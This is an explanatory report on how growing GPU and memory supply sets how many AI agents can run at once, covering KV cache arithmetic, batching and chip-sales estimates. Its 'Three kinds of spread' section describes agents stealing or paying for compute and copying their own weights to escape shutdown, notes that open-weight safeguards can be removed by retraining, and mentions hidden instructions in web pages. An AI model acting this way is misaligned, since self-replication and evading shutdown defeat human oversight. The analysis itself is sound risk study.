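# GPU supply and the spread of autonomous AI agents

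## What does it take to run an AI agent, and why would more GPUs mean more agents?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and each running agent uses some of a chip's memory and computing time. The number of agents that can run at once therefore depends on how many chips exist, and only people with access to those chips can run them. Chip production is growing fast, and some people conclude that agents will soon be cheap and plentiful, and that criminals, or agents that nobody controls, will do damage earlier than most forecasts assume.

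### Chips, weights and tokens

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw computer graphics, but parallel calculation also suits neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models. A neural network passes data through layers of connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model.

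To produce output, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the incoming text by the weights of one layer after another. The multiplications within a layer are mostly independent, so a GPU can do thousands of them at once. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) estimated in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* that a single pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 350 billion arithmetic operations.

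Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job, and people often use "GPU" loosely for all of them. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The most expensive part of such a chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and can be read very fast. A model's weights have to be in this memory while the model runs.

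Language models process text in tokens, chunks that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Steinhardt used that ratio but suspected that two tokens per word might be more accurate. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token normally requires another pass through the network. The model's context is the text it can use at a given moment: the user's instructions, any documents, and the model's own earlier output. Context also takes up memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for it in the KV cache.

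GPUs are used both to train AI models and to run them. Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them in response to examples. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), pre-training, the stage of training that uses the most computing power, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference needs far less hardware per user, but it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

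Running an agent is inference, so someone who wants to run one doesn't have to pay for training. But there is upward pressure on the cost of inference per task. Since early 2025, developers have gained more and more of their improvements from computing power at the time of use, with "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A more capable agent may therefore occupy a GPU for longer.

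Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database adds up different chips using a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second at its peak divided by the same figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for agents. In a finding listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

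### What turns a model into an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. A surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold, turns that text into actions. Suppose a user wants to know why a website keeps crashing. The harness sends the model this goal and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command. The model outputs a request to open the server's log. The harness opens the log and adds its contents to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and may output a request to test a fix. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit.

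In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) offers a one-line definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had long avoided the word "agent" and had once collected 211 definitions of it from people on Twitter. By his definition, an agent's short-term memory is just the record of earlier steps in its context.

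*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set four stricter tests for the 30 leading products it documented, rather than choosing among existing definitions. An agent had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks of various kinds. Two of the five browser agents in the index gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

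The loop increases demand for hardware. A chatbot sits idle while a person reads its answer, but an agent can keep generating tokens for hours as its context fills with files and tool results. Its user can start ten more agents in the meantime, so reading and typing speed no longer limits how much inference a person can use.

### Whose hardware the agent runs on

The harness can run on an ordinary laptop. Only the model needs powerful hardware, and the two can be in different places. Most agents today call a company's model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The harness sends the context to the company's data centre and gets tokens back. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose leading models are closed, meaning the developers don't release the weights. An agent that calls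 a model through an API still needs a GPU, but it uses somebody else's, and the user pays by the token.

The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on a home or office computer with enough memory, or on GPUs rented from a cloud company.

This difference determines who can stop the agent. A company that serves a closed model can watch for abuse, refuse requests, change the model for everyone at once or close an account. With an open-weight model, the user can remove the safeguards by retraining it, and as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses, the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. If the user rents GPUs, the cloud company may not know what they are running, but it can switch the machine off. So a person can run an agent without owning a GPU, and for most users the price of tokens matters more than the price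 of chips. Owning hardware matters most to people who want nobody else to have control over their agent.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that hardware can be used to run large numbers of AI workers is older than today's agents. Steinhardt gave a widely read version in June 2023, in the first of his "GPT-2030" essays, which forecast what a large language model would look like in 2030. He reasoned that training a model means running many copies of it in parallel, so whoever trained it will still have the hardware afterwards and can use it to run copies.

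Steinhardt first did the calculation for GPT-3. Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and one pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of compute could run roughly 9 × 10¹¹ passes, each producing one token. He estimated that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, 9 × 10¹¹ tokens would take a person about 3,400 years of continuous thinking.

For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data, the compute needed to run a model grows only with the square root of the compute used to train it. The number of tokens the model could process with its training compute therefore also grows with the square root, about 180-fold. GPT-3 was too large for its training compute, which adds a further factor of four. That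 gave 2.5 million years of work. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million, mainly because he expected training data to run short, and gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasted no more than about 1.2 years, the same hardware could run some 1.5 million copies at human speed. He also concluded that such a system could be misused to attack very many computer networks at the same time.

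The arithmetic is sound, but it measures a "year of work" in tokens. Steinhardt warned that models are wordy and that their skills differ from people's, and he expected the 2030 system to need resetting or steering after several human-equivalent days. If anything, he was too cautious about capabilities. He cited a forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, but systems from Google and OpenAI did so in 2025.

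Two gaps matter more for the question of spread. The million or so copies run on the hardware of the organisation that trained the model, so the calculation covers only what one rich developer could do. One reader also objected in the comments that the essay didn't discuss misalignment, the possibility that the system would itself be an adversary.

### Five links from chips to harm

The claim that a growing supply of GPUs brings threats closer needs a longer chain of reasoning than Steinhardt's, with five links:

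1. Manufacturers make more chips, and more memory to go with them.
2. Running an agent gets cheaper.
3. More people can run more agents.
4. Some people misuse agents, or some agents run without anyone's control.
5. Harm comes sooner than it otherwise would.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Chip production grows only as fast as its slowest input, which in late 2025 was perhaps high-bandwidth memory, made mostly by three companies. Even if the chips arrive, agents may not get cheaper, because what a user pays also depends on how many others want the same GPU time. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's leading chip cost six times as much in 2022 as in 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. But estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) suggest that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

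Cheaper agents need not mean more people with agents, because a small group can use much of the new capacity. According to one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. As for misuse, many users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove a model's safeguards.

Harm may also lag behind capability, or defenders may keep up. Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a powerful model from Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the last link, because three months is a short time and a poll of individuals will miss most attacks on companies. But it does show why the number of victims can't be inferred from the number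 of chips.

Even if one step in the argument fails, the conclusion may still be true. Better software can make agents cheaper without any new chips, and a single company's agents could do serious damage even if nobody else could afford to run any.

### Three kinds of spread

People who talk about agents "spreading" can mean quite different things, and more GPUs affect them differently.

The most common kind of spread is ordinary deployment, where people and firms run agents for their own legitimate purposes. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of respondents from 1,993 companies, in which 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This kind of spread depends on price and usefulness, so extra hardware directly increases it. Legitimate agents can still do harm by accident, or when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that they process.

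Agents help malicious users more than chatbots do, because an agent can carry out an attack itself, such as breaking into a website, instead of leaving that to the user. The global supply of GPUs may matter little to a criminal who needs only a few. The criminal also needs a capable model that nobody will switch off, which means an open-weight model, stolen weights, or an account with a company that doesn't notice the misuse.

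In self-sustaining spread, an agent would keep itself running without a willing owner by paying for or stealing computing power and setting up working copies of itself there. Researchers call the copying step self-replication. An agent that calls a company's closed model has no weights to copy. It can duplicate its harness and access key, but every duplicate stops working when the company blocks the key. An agent that can access the weights it runs on, as is possible with an open model, could move all of itself if it found a machine with enough memory.

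The categories can run into each other. A criminal could release an agent built to persist, and then lose control of it.

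## How much memory and computing does one agent use?

A running agent needs space in a chip's fast memory for the model's weights and its own KV cache. Any number of agents using the same model can share the weights, but each agent's cache grows with its context. In a short chat, the weights take up nearly all the space. An agent that has opened a few dozen files can need several gigabytes of cache, and the chip normally has to read all of it for every token it produces. Memory capacity or bandwidth therefore tends to limit chips that run agents before arithmetic speed does.

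### Reading the context and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the text the harness has sent. All the text is available from the start, so the chip can load one layer's weights, apply them to thousands of tokens together and then move to the next layer. Each weight fetched from memory is used in thousands of multiplications, and the stage takes about as long as the multiplications do.

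In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, making a separate pass through the network for each. If it serves a single agent, each weight it fetches is used in just one multiplication. The processor finishes these calculations almost immediately, then sits idle until more weights arrive. The speed of decode therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second.

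For this reason, the internet company Cloudflare runs the two stages on separate servers, which lets its engineers tune each server for its own bottleneck (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, 2026). The 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30 after the change, according to the Korean version of the same post, *초대형 언어 모델을 실행하기 위한 기반 다지기*.

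An agent goes through both stages at every turn of its loop, and it reads far more than it writes. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured this with a benchmark that replays its own staff's recorded sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. For the firm's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a median of 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens per request. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

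### What the chip has to store

The KV cache is used in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones to determine how much each one matters, then mixes their values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the chip stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

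Three formulas give a first estimate of what a model needs. "Parameters" here means the individual weights.

Weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

KV cache per token in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Maximum speed in steps per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per step

The 2 in the cache formula stands for the key and the value. A layer runs attention in several parallel units called heads, and the head size is the length of one head's key or value.

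A hypothetical model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 32 billion × 4 / 8 bytes, or 16 GB, for its weights. If it has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, about 0.26 MB. A context of 32,768 tokens, perhaps 25,000 words, then needs 8.6 GB of cache. At 262,144 tokens, which some current models accept, the cache grows to 68.7 GB, more than four times the size of the weights.

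The table shows how many such agents fit on one chip, counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes and ignoring overhead.

| Chip memory | Left after the weights | Agents with 32,768 tokens | Agents with 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 8 GB | 0 | 0 |
| 80 GB | 64 GB | 7 | 0 |
| 288 GB | 272 GB | 31 | 3 |

A 24 GB card, found in some expensive gaming computers, is slightly too small, because the weights and one cache take up 24.6 GB. It could still run the agent with a somewhat shorter context. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory, 3.6 times the 80 GB of a standard H100, but it holds 4.4 times as many agents because it stores the weights only once and can use all the extra memory for caches.

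SemiAnalysis's tests show the same effect on real machines. An eight-chip B300 server has 50% more memory than a B200 server, but nearly twice the space for agents once DeepSeek V4 Pro is loaded. Quilici and colleagues found room for about 43 million tokens of cache on the B300s and 22 million on the B200s.

The invented model can process a prompt much faster in prefill than in decode. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a prompt of 32,768 tokens takes 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, leaving out attention. A chip that can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a B300 can do at 16-bit precision, needs at least 0.8 seconds for that. If the chip processed the tokens one by one, as in decode, it would have to read the 16 GB of weights 32,768 times, which would take more than a minute at 8 TB/s.

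### Why one chip serves many agents together

Serving software groups requests from many agents into a batch, because running one agent per chip would waste most of the chip's computing capacity. At each step, the chip reads each weight once, applies it to the newest token of every agent in the batch, and produces one new token for each agent.

If one agent with 32,768 tokens of context has the 288 GB chip to itself, the chip reads the weights and one cache for each token, 24.6 GB in all. At 8 TB/s, it can do this at most 325 times a second. If the chip serves 31 such agents, it can produce a token for each of them while reading the weights only once, but it has to read all 31 caches, for a total of 282 GB. Each agent then gets at most about 28 tokens a second, or 1,700 a minute, which is still more than three times Steinhardt's estimate of human thinking speed, 500 tokens a minute.

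With 31 agents instead of one, the chip produces about 880 tokens a second in total, up from 325. Batching helps much more when contexts are short. If each agent had a context of 1,024 tokens, all 31 could get up to 329 tokens a second apiece, and the chip's total output would be about 21 times what it could produce for one agent. This is because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch but reads each agent's cache separately, and when contexts are long, the caches are most of what it reads.

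There is also a limit from arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out the best batch size for the simple case of one chip, short contexts and a model that uses all its weights for every token. The time per token is whichever is longer, reading the weights or doing the sums:

Time per token = max(bytes per parameter × parameters / bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size / operations per second)

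As the batch grows, the first term stays the same and the second rises. Up to the point where they are equal, additional agents cost almost nothing. Beyond it, every additional agent slows down all the others, and the cost per token stops falling. Setting the terms equal gives the best batch size:

Best batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second / (2 × bandwidth)

For the invented model on the 288 GB chip, this comes to about 78 agents. But with contexts of 32,768 tokens, the chip's memory is full at 31 agents, too few to keep its processor busy.

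Adding chips to speed up one agent soon stops helping. Several chips can each hold part of the weights and read them at the same time, but they have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes a few millionths of a second. With a short context, the invented model could run on one chip at up to 500 tokens a second. Erdil's rough formula puts the fastest arrangement at about four chips, with nearly 1,000 tokens a second. Eight chips would be slower than four, because the exchanges would add more time than the faster reading saved. Erdil compared this simple theory with the commercial services that ran two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The fastest service was within a factor of two of the predicted speed, and its price was less than twice the estimated cost of renting the chips.

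Speculative decoding is a common way to generate more than one token per step. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the agent gets several tokens from one read of the large model's weights.

### When agents can share a cache

Two agents can share the part of a cache that covers identical text at the beginning of their contexts. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so if the contexts differ at the tenth token, the caches differ from there on, even if the next hundred pages are the same. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, its benchmark puts a unique marker in the first turn of every replayed session to keep results accurate. The marker stops sessions from sharing the cache for the text that follows it, but each session can still reuse its own cache from one turn to the next.

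Agents that run in the same harness often begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions. If the first 8,192 of their 32,768 tokens were identical, the 288 GB chip would have to store that part only once and could hold 41 agents of the invented model instead of 31. Copies of one agent that start from the same long document and then work on different questions could save much more memory, while agents on unrelated jobs save almost none.

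### Smaller weights and smaller caches

The invented model is already quantised, meaning that its owner stores its numbers with fewer bits than the developer used in training. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for released weights, it would need 64 GB. An 80 GB chip would then have room for only one agent with 32,768 tokens, rather than seven such agents. Formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computing, as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains, and developers have been moving to lower precision as new chips support it. Using too few bits makes a model's output worse. The owner can also quantise the cache. With one byte per number instead of two, the 24 GB card could hold one agent after all, and the 288 GB chip could hold 63 instead of 31. The 63 agents would run about as fast as the 31 did, because the chip would read about the same number of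 bytes per step.

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model must be held in 800 GB of memory, but producing one token for one agent means reading only about 25 GB of weights. When many agents share the chips, part of this saving disappears, because different tokens need different experts and the chips end up reading most of the model at each step. The arithmetic for each token still involves only 49 billion parameters.

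Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would take 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Quilici and colleagues found that the model didn't fit on a server with eight B200 chips.

Developers have also made the cache smaller. In many models, several attention heads share the same keys and values. The invented model has 8 shared sets, and its cache would be eight times as large if it had 64 heads with separate keys and values. Other models compress the keys and values, or limit some layers to the most recent text. DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted 43 million tokens on eight B300s, which have about 2,300 GB of memory between them. Even if the weights took up no room, its cache could use at most 54 kilobytes per token. That is about a fifth of the invented model's figure, although DeepSeek V4 Pro is 50 times as large.

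Alibaba's Qwen3.5 goes further by replacing ordinary attention in some layers with a running summary that stays the same size however long the context gets. If three quarters of the invented model's layers worked like this, its cache would shrink to about a quarter and the 24 GB card could hold three agents with 32,768 tokens each. But a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long text.

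This makes it hard to say how much memory "an agent" needs. The cache formula works for ordinary models with grouped heads but overestimates the cache for the newer designs, sometimes several times over. The number of parameters can be used to estimate the memory needed for the weights, but it is a very poor guide to the size of the cache.

### Keeping caches between turns

An agent sends its whole context again at each turn, but the chip has already processed nearly all of that text. If the cache is still available, the chip only has to prefill the new part. For the invented model, a B300 running at full arithmetic speed would take more than two seconds to prefill a context of 88,000 tokens, but less than a thirtieth of a second to prefill 1,000 new tokens.

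Cloudflare worked with its heaviest internal users so that they labelled the requests belonging to each session. This raised the share of input tokens it could take from cache at peak times from 60% to 80%, and so halved the share its chips had to process afresh, from 40% to 20%.

The labels matter because a cache is useful only if the next request reaches the chip that holds it, or one that can fetch it quickly. In a test of the MiniMax M3 model, Quilici and colleagues ran 32 sessions at once on a system in which each chip kept its own caches. The system found only 28.8% of the input in cache, when 96% would have been possible. If a session with 300,000 tokens returned to a chip that didn't hold its cache, all of those tokens had to be processed again.

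Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load. While an agent waits, the serving software can move its cache from the chip's fast memory to the server's cheaper, slower ordinary memory or to a solid-state drive. Loading an 8.6 GB cache back over a 64 GB/s link takes about 0.13 seconds, which is much quicker than recomputing it. In one test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, this offloading raised output by 81.7% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted.

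In SemiAnalysis's tests, the B300 server ran 384 sessions and found 91% of its input in fast memory and another 1.4% in ordinary memory. The B200 server ran 196 sessions but found only 73% in fast memory and fetched nearly 20% from ordinary memory. Offloading worked poorly on older H200 chips when there were many users. The chips had so little fast memory to spare that they depended on ordinary memory all the time and responded far too slowly.

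Because agents spend so much time waiting, "agents running at once" can mean either agents with a session in progress or agents writing at the same moment. SemiAnalysis counts 384 sessions in progress, many of them waiting for a tool at any given moment, whereas the 31 agents in the worked example are all writing at once. A server can support many more agents of the first kind, so counts for identical hardware can differ several-fold depending on which meaning is used.

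### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the measure used to calculate the 4.6-fold annual growth in the world's agent capacity. The index estimates how many typical agent requests a chip can serve at once. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in cache and brings about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The result depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, the size and bandwidth of its memory, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and whether it supports low-precision calculation.

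On this index, one GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large linked racks, serves about 8 times the agent load of an H200. This is far more than the difference in any single specification. A GB300 has about twice the memory of an H200 and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Much of the rest can come from how the chips are linked. Nvidia connects 72 GB300s closely enough to share one copy of a model, while a standard H200 server has eight chips. A model that needs 800 GB leaves 41 GB per chip for caches when spread over eight H200s with 141 GB each, but 277 GB per chip, nearly seven times as much, when spread over 72 GB300s. This calculation doesn't fully account for Epoch AI's index, but it shows how a chip with twice the memory can hold several times as many agents.

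Other comparisons of the same generations of chips give quite different ratios:

- NVIDIA, in *NVIDIA Blackwell Leads on First Agentic AI Infrastructure Benchmark* (2026), reports that a GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system. The figure comes from AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts the agents a system can serve at a guaranteed speed.
- Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, gives a figure of up to 50 times the output per megawatt, compared with the H200's generation. Nvidia took it from SemiAnalysis's benchmark data.
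- For Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's claim of up to 30 times the agent output per megawatt of a GB300 rack. Epoch AI's index puts the improvement per chip at 2.2 times.

Some of the disagreement comes from the unit, since a megawatt powers different numbers of old and new chips. But the required speed matters more than one might expect. According to Forkast, AgentPerf's tiers range from 20 to 180 tokens a second per agent. If speed doesn't matter, a chip with an H200's memory can hold 14 agents running the invented model with 32,768 tokens of context, and the 288 GB chip can hold 31. If each agent must get at least 100 tokens a second, the chips can serve 3 and 7. At 200 tokens a second, the older chip can't serve any agents, and the newer one can serve 2. A vendor can therefore get almost any ratio by choosing a speed that the older chip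 can barely reach, and "up to" claims usually rest on such a choice. The think tank IFP also points out that the widely advertised 30-fold advantage of Nvidia's newer chips over the H200 doesn't account for their price.

Epoch AI's figure of 8 is more useful than these because it is based on the same workload for every chip. But it is calculated from specifications and leaves out how mature the software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300's real throughput was about half the estimate.

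An error of that size need not change comparisons between chips. If an H200 also reached half its estimate, the ratio between the two chips would still be 8. The H200 may well do worse on new models, because programmers put most of their effort into current hardware. Quilici and colleagues found that chips of its generation struggled with Kimi K3, partly because nobody had prioritized tuning the software for them. The error does affect estimates of how many agents a stock of chips can run, since real systems may reach perhaps half the index.

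That shortfall can change quickly without new hardware. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, one change to the scheduling of prefill and decode raised output by 141%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

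## How fast is the world's supply of AI computing growing?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. By mid-2026 the total was probably a little over 30 million. The computing power they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Capacity for running agents has grown faster, because newer chips have more memory and better links to each other. Further growth depends on a few suppliers, above all the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, and on spending, which has been rising by about 70% a year.

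### How much computing exists

The estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It covers all the chips that designers had sold, including those that weren't running yet. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia may also book a sale when its chips go to a server maker, before any data centre has them. If the typical delay between sale and use was one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it was two quarters, the number falls to 12 million. The delay has such a large effect because sales are growing fast, with two fifths of the total sold in the previous six months.

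Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025. The total grew an estimated 2.6-fold over the following year, to roughly 33 million. Assuming the same delays as before, between 20 and 26 million of those were running in mid-2026. If sales keep growing at their recent rate, the total sold will pass 50 million around the end of 2026.

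Published totals are easy to misread because some count physical chips and others count H100-equivalents. The two numbers were about the same in late 2025, when weak older chips roughly offset strong new ones. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and that doubling every nine months would take the number to about 200 million by the end of 2028. But the 20 million was a count from late 2025, and the nine-month doubling applies to computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much computing power.

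Stanford's AI Index gives a lower total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* restated as "17.1 million GPUs by early 2026". The index probably drew on an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, since it uses the growth rate Epoch was publishing at the time, 3.3× a year.

All these totals are estimates, since most designers don't publish their sales. Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and sometimes revises them substantially. In March 2026 it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. That removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the world total. The total is fairly robust because Nvidia's chips make up about two thirds of it, and Nvidia discloses more than its rivals do. The total covers only dedicated AI chips from the five largest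 designers, so it leaves out the gaming cards that individuals might use to run small models.

### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3× to 2.5×

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and doubling every seven months. In October, it published a lower figure of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The figures differ because they cover different periods, not because growth suddenly slowed between January and October. The January estimate came from fitting one exponential curve to every quarter since the start of 2022, including those in 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold.

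The surge began after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Nvidia sold about 32,000 of them in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023, and each did about three times as much calculation as the A100 it replaced. The company's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion in one fiscal year, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Such a jump is much easier from a small base, so a growth curve that starts in 2024 and excludes it is a better guide to what the industry can do now.

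Over three years, growth of 3.3× a year (a doubling every seven months) multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while growth of 2.5× a year multiplies them by 16. A projection to 2029 that assumed the seven-month doubling would therefore need to be cut by more than half.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Sales of Google's TPU chips suggest growth isn't slowing. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, about two thirds of what all five designers together had sold in the second quarter of 2025. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips had risen 221% in a year, and its chief executive said its AI business could double in 2027 (Fierce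 Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*).

Both the 3.3× and the 2.5× describe sales per quarter. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total computing power sold to date grows at the same rate, but after a surge in sales it grows faster for a while, because each new quarter is large compared with everything before it. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that the total grew about 4.4-fold in 2024, 3-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so its growth rate has fallen almost to that of sales. Even at 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. Retired chips therefore hardly affect the total, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract them.

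Sales of AI computing power have grown partly because buyers spend more and partly because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala calculated in August 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Spending grew 70% a year, so the total computing power sold grew about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). Part of the 49% came from buyers moving towards cheaper chips, rather than from better engineering. In late 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200. But Epoch AI prices a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, and a customer who rents one from Google pays more.

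### Why agent capacity has grown faster

H100-equivalents leave out memory, and the estimates that take it into account show faster growth:

| What is counted | Chips included | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit calculation | Sold in each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| Peak 8-bit calculation | All sold to date | 2.6×, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Memory bandwidth | All shipped to date | 4.1× a year, up to early 2026 |
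| Capacity to serve agents | Sold in each quarter | 3.3×, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Capacity to serve agents | All sold to date | 4.6×, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

Epoch AI estimated the total memory bandwidth shipped at 68 to 75 million TB/s, about as much as nine million B300s would have. The hardest part was separating H100 sales from H200 sales, which Nvidia reports together although the H200 has 76% more memory. The researchers estimated the mix from indirect evidence, such as press reports of unsold H200s and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million chips of that generation. The 4.1× annual growth in bandwidth isn't comparable with the 2.6× for calculation, because it covers earlier and faster years. Over a comparable period, calculation grew 3.4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so the annual multiple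 for bandwidth was about a fifth higher.

Capacity to serve agents pulled much further ahead when measured by the Inference Performance Index. The 90% interval for its growth, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about how many of each chip the designers sold, but not the possibility that the index overstates or understates the performance of new chips.

Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its agent capacity. The B300 and GB300 alone accounted for 47% of agent capacity, and Google's TPU v7 for another 14%. Nearly four fifths of agent capacity was less than a year old. A company that stopped buying chips in 2024 would still own a lot of peak computing power, but only a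 tiny share of agent capacity.

Blackwell's advantage depends on the measure. A GB300 can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, and on Epoch AI's index it can serve 8 times the agent load. In the first results from AgentPerf, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, one GB300 supported 57.5 coding agents and one H200 supported only 1.4, a ratio of about 41 (Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*). With that ratio, the world's agent capacity would have grown by even more than 4.6×. But AgentPerf's minimum speed counts heavily against older chips, so the index is better suited to a world total that includes all kinds of agents.

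In May 2026, Epoch AI's researchers found with an earlier model that capacity would grow about 3.4× a year for both short and long contexts. The result probably differs from the November index because the earlier model assumed that chips process every prompt from scratch. The index assumes that nearly all of the context comes from cache, as it usually can for real coding agents, so the 4.6× figure is probably more accurate for them.

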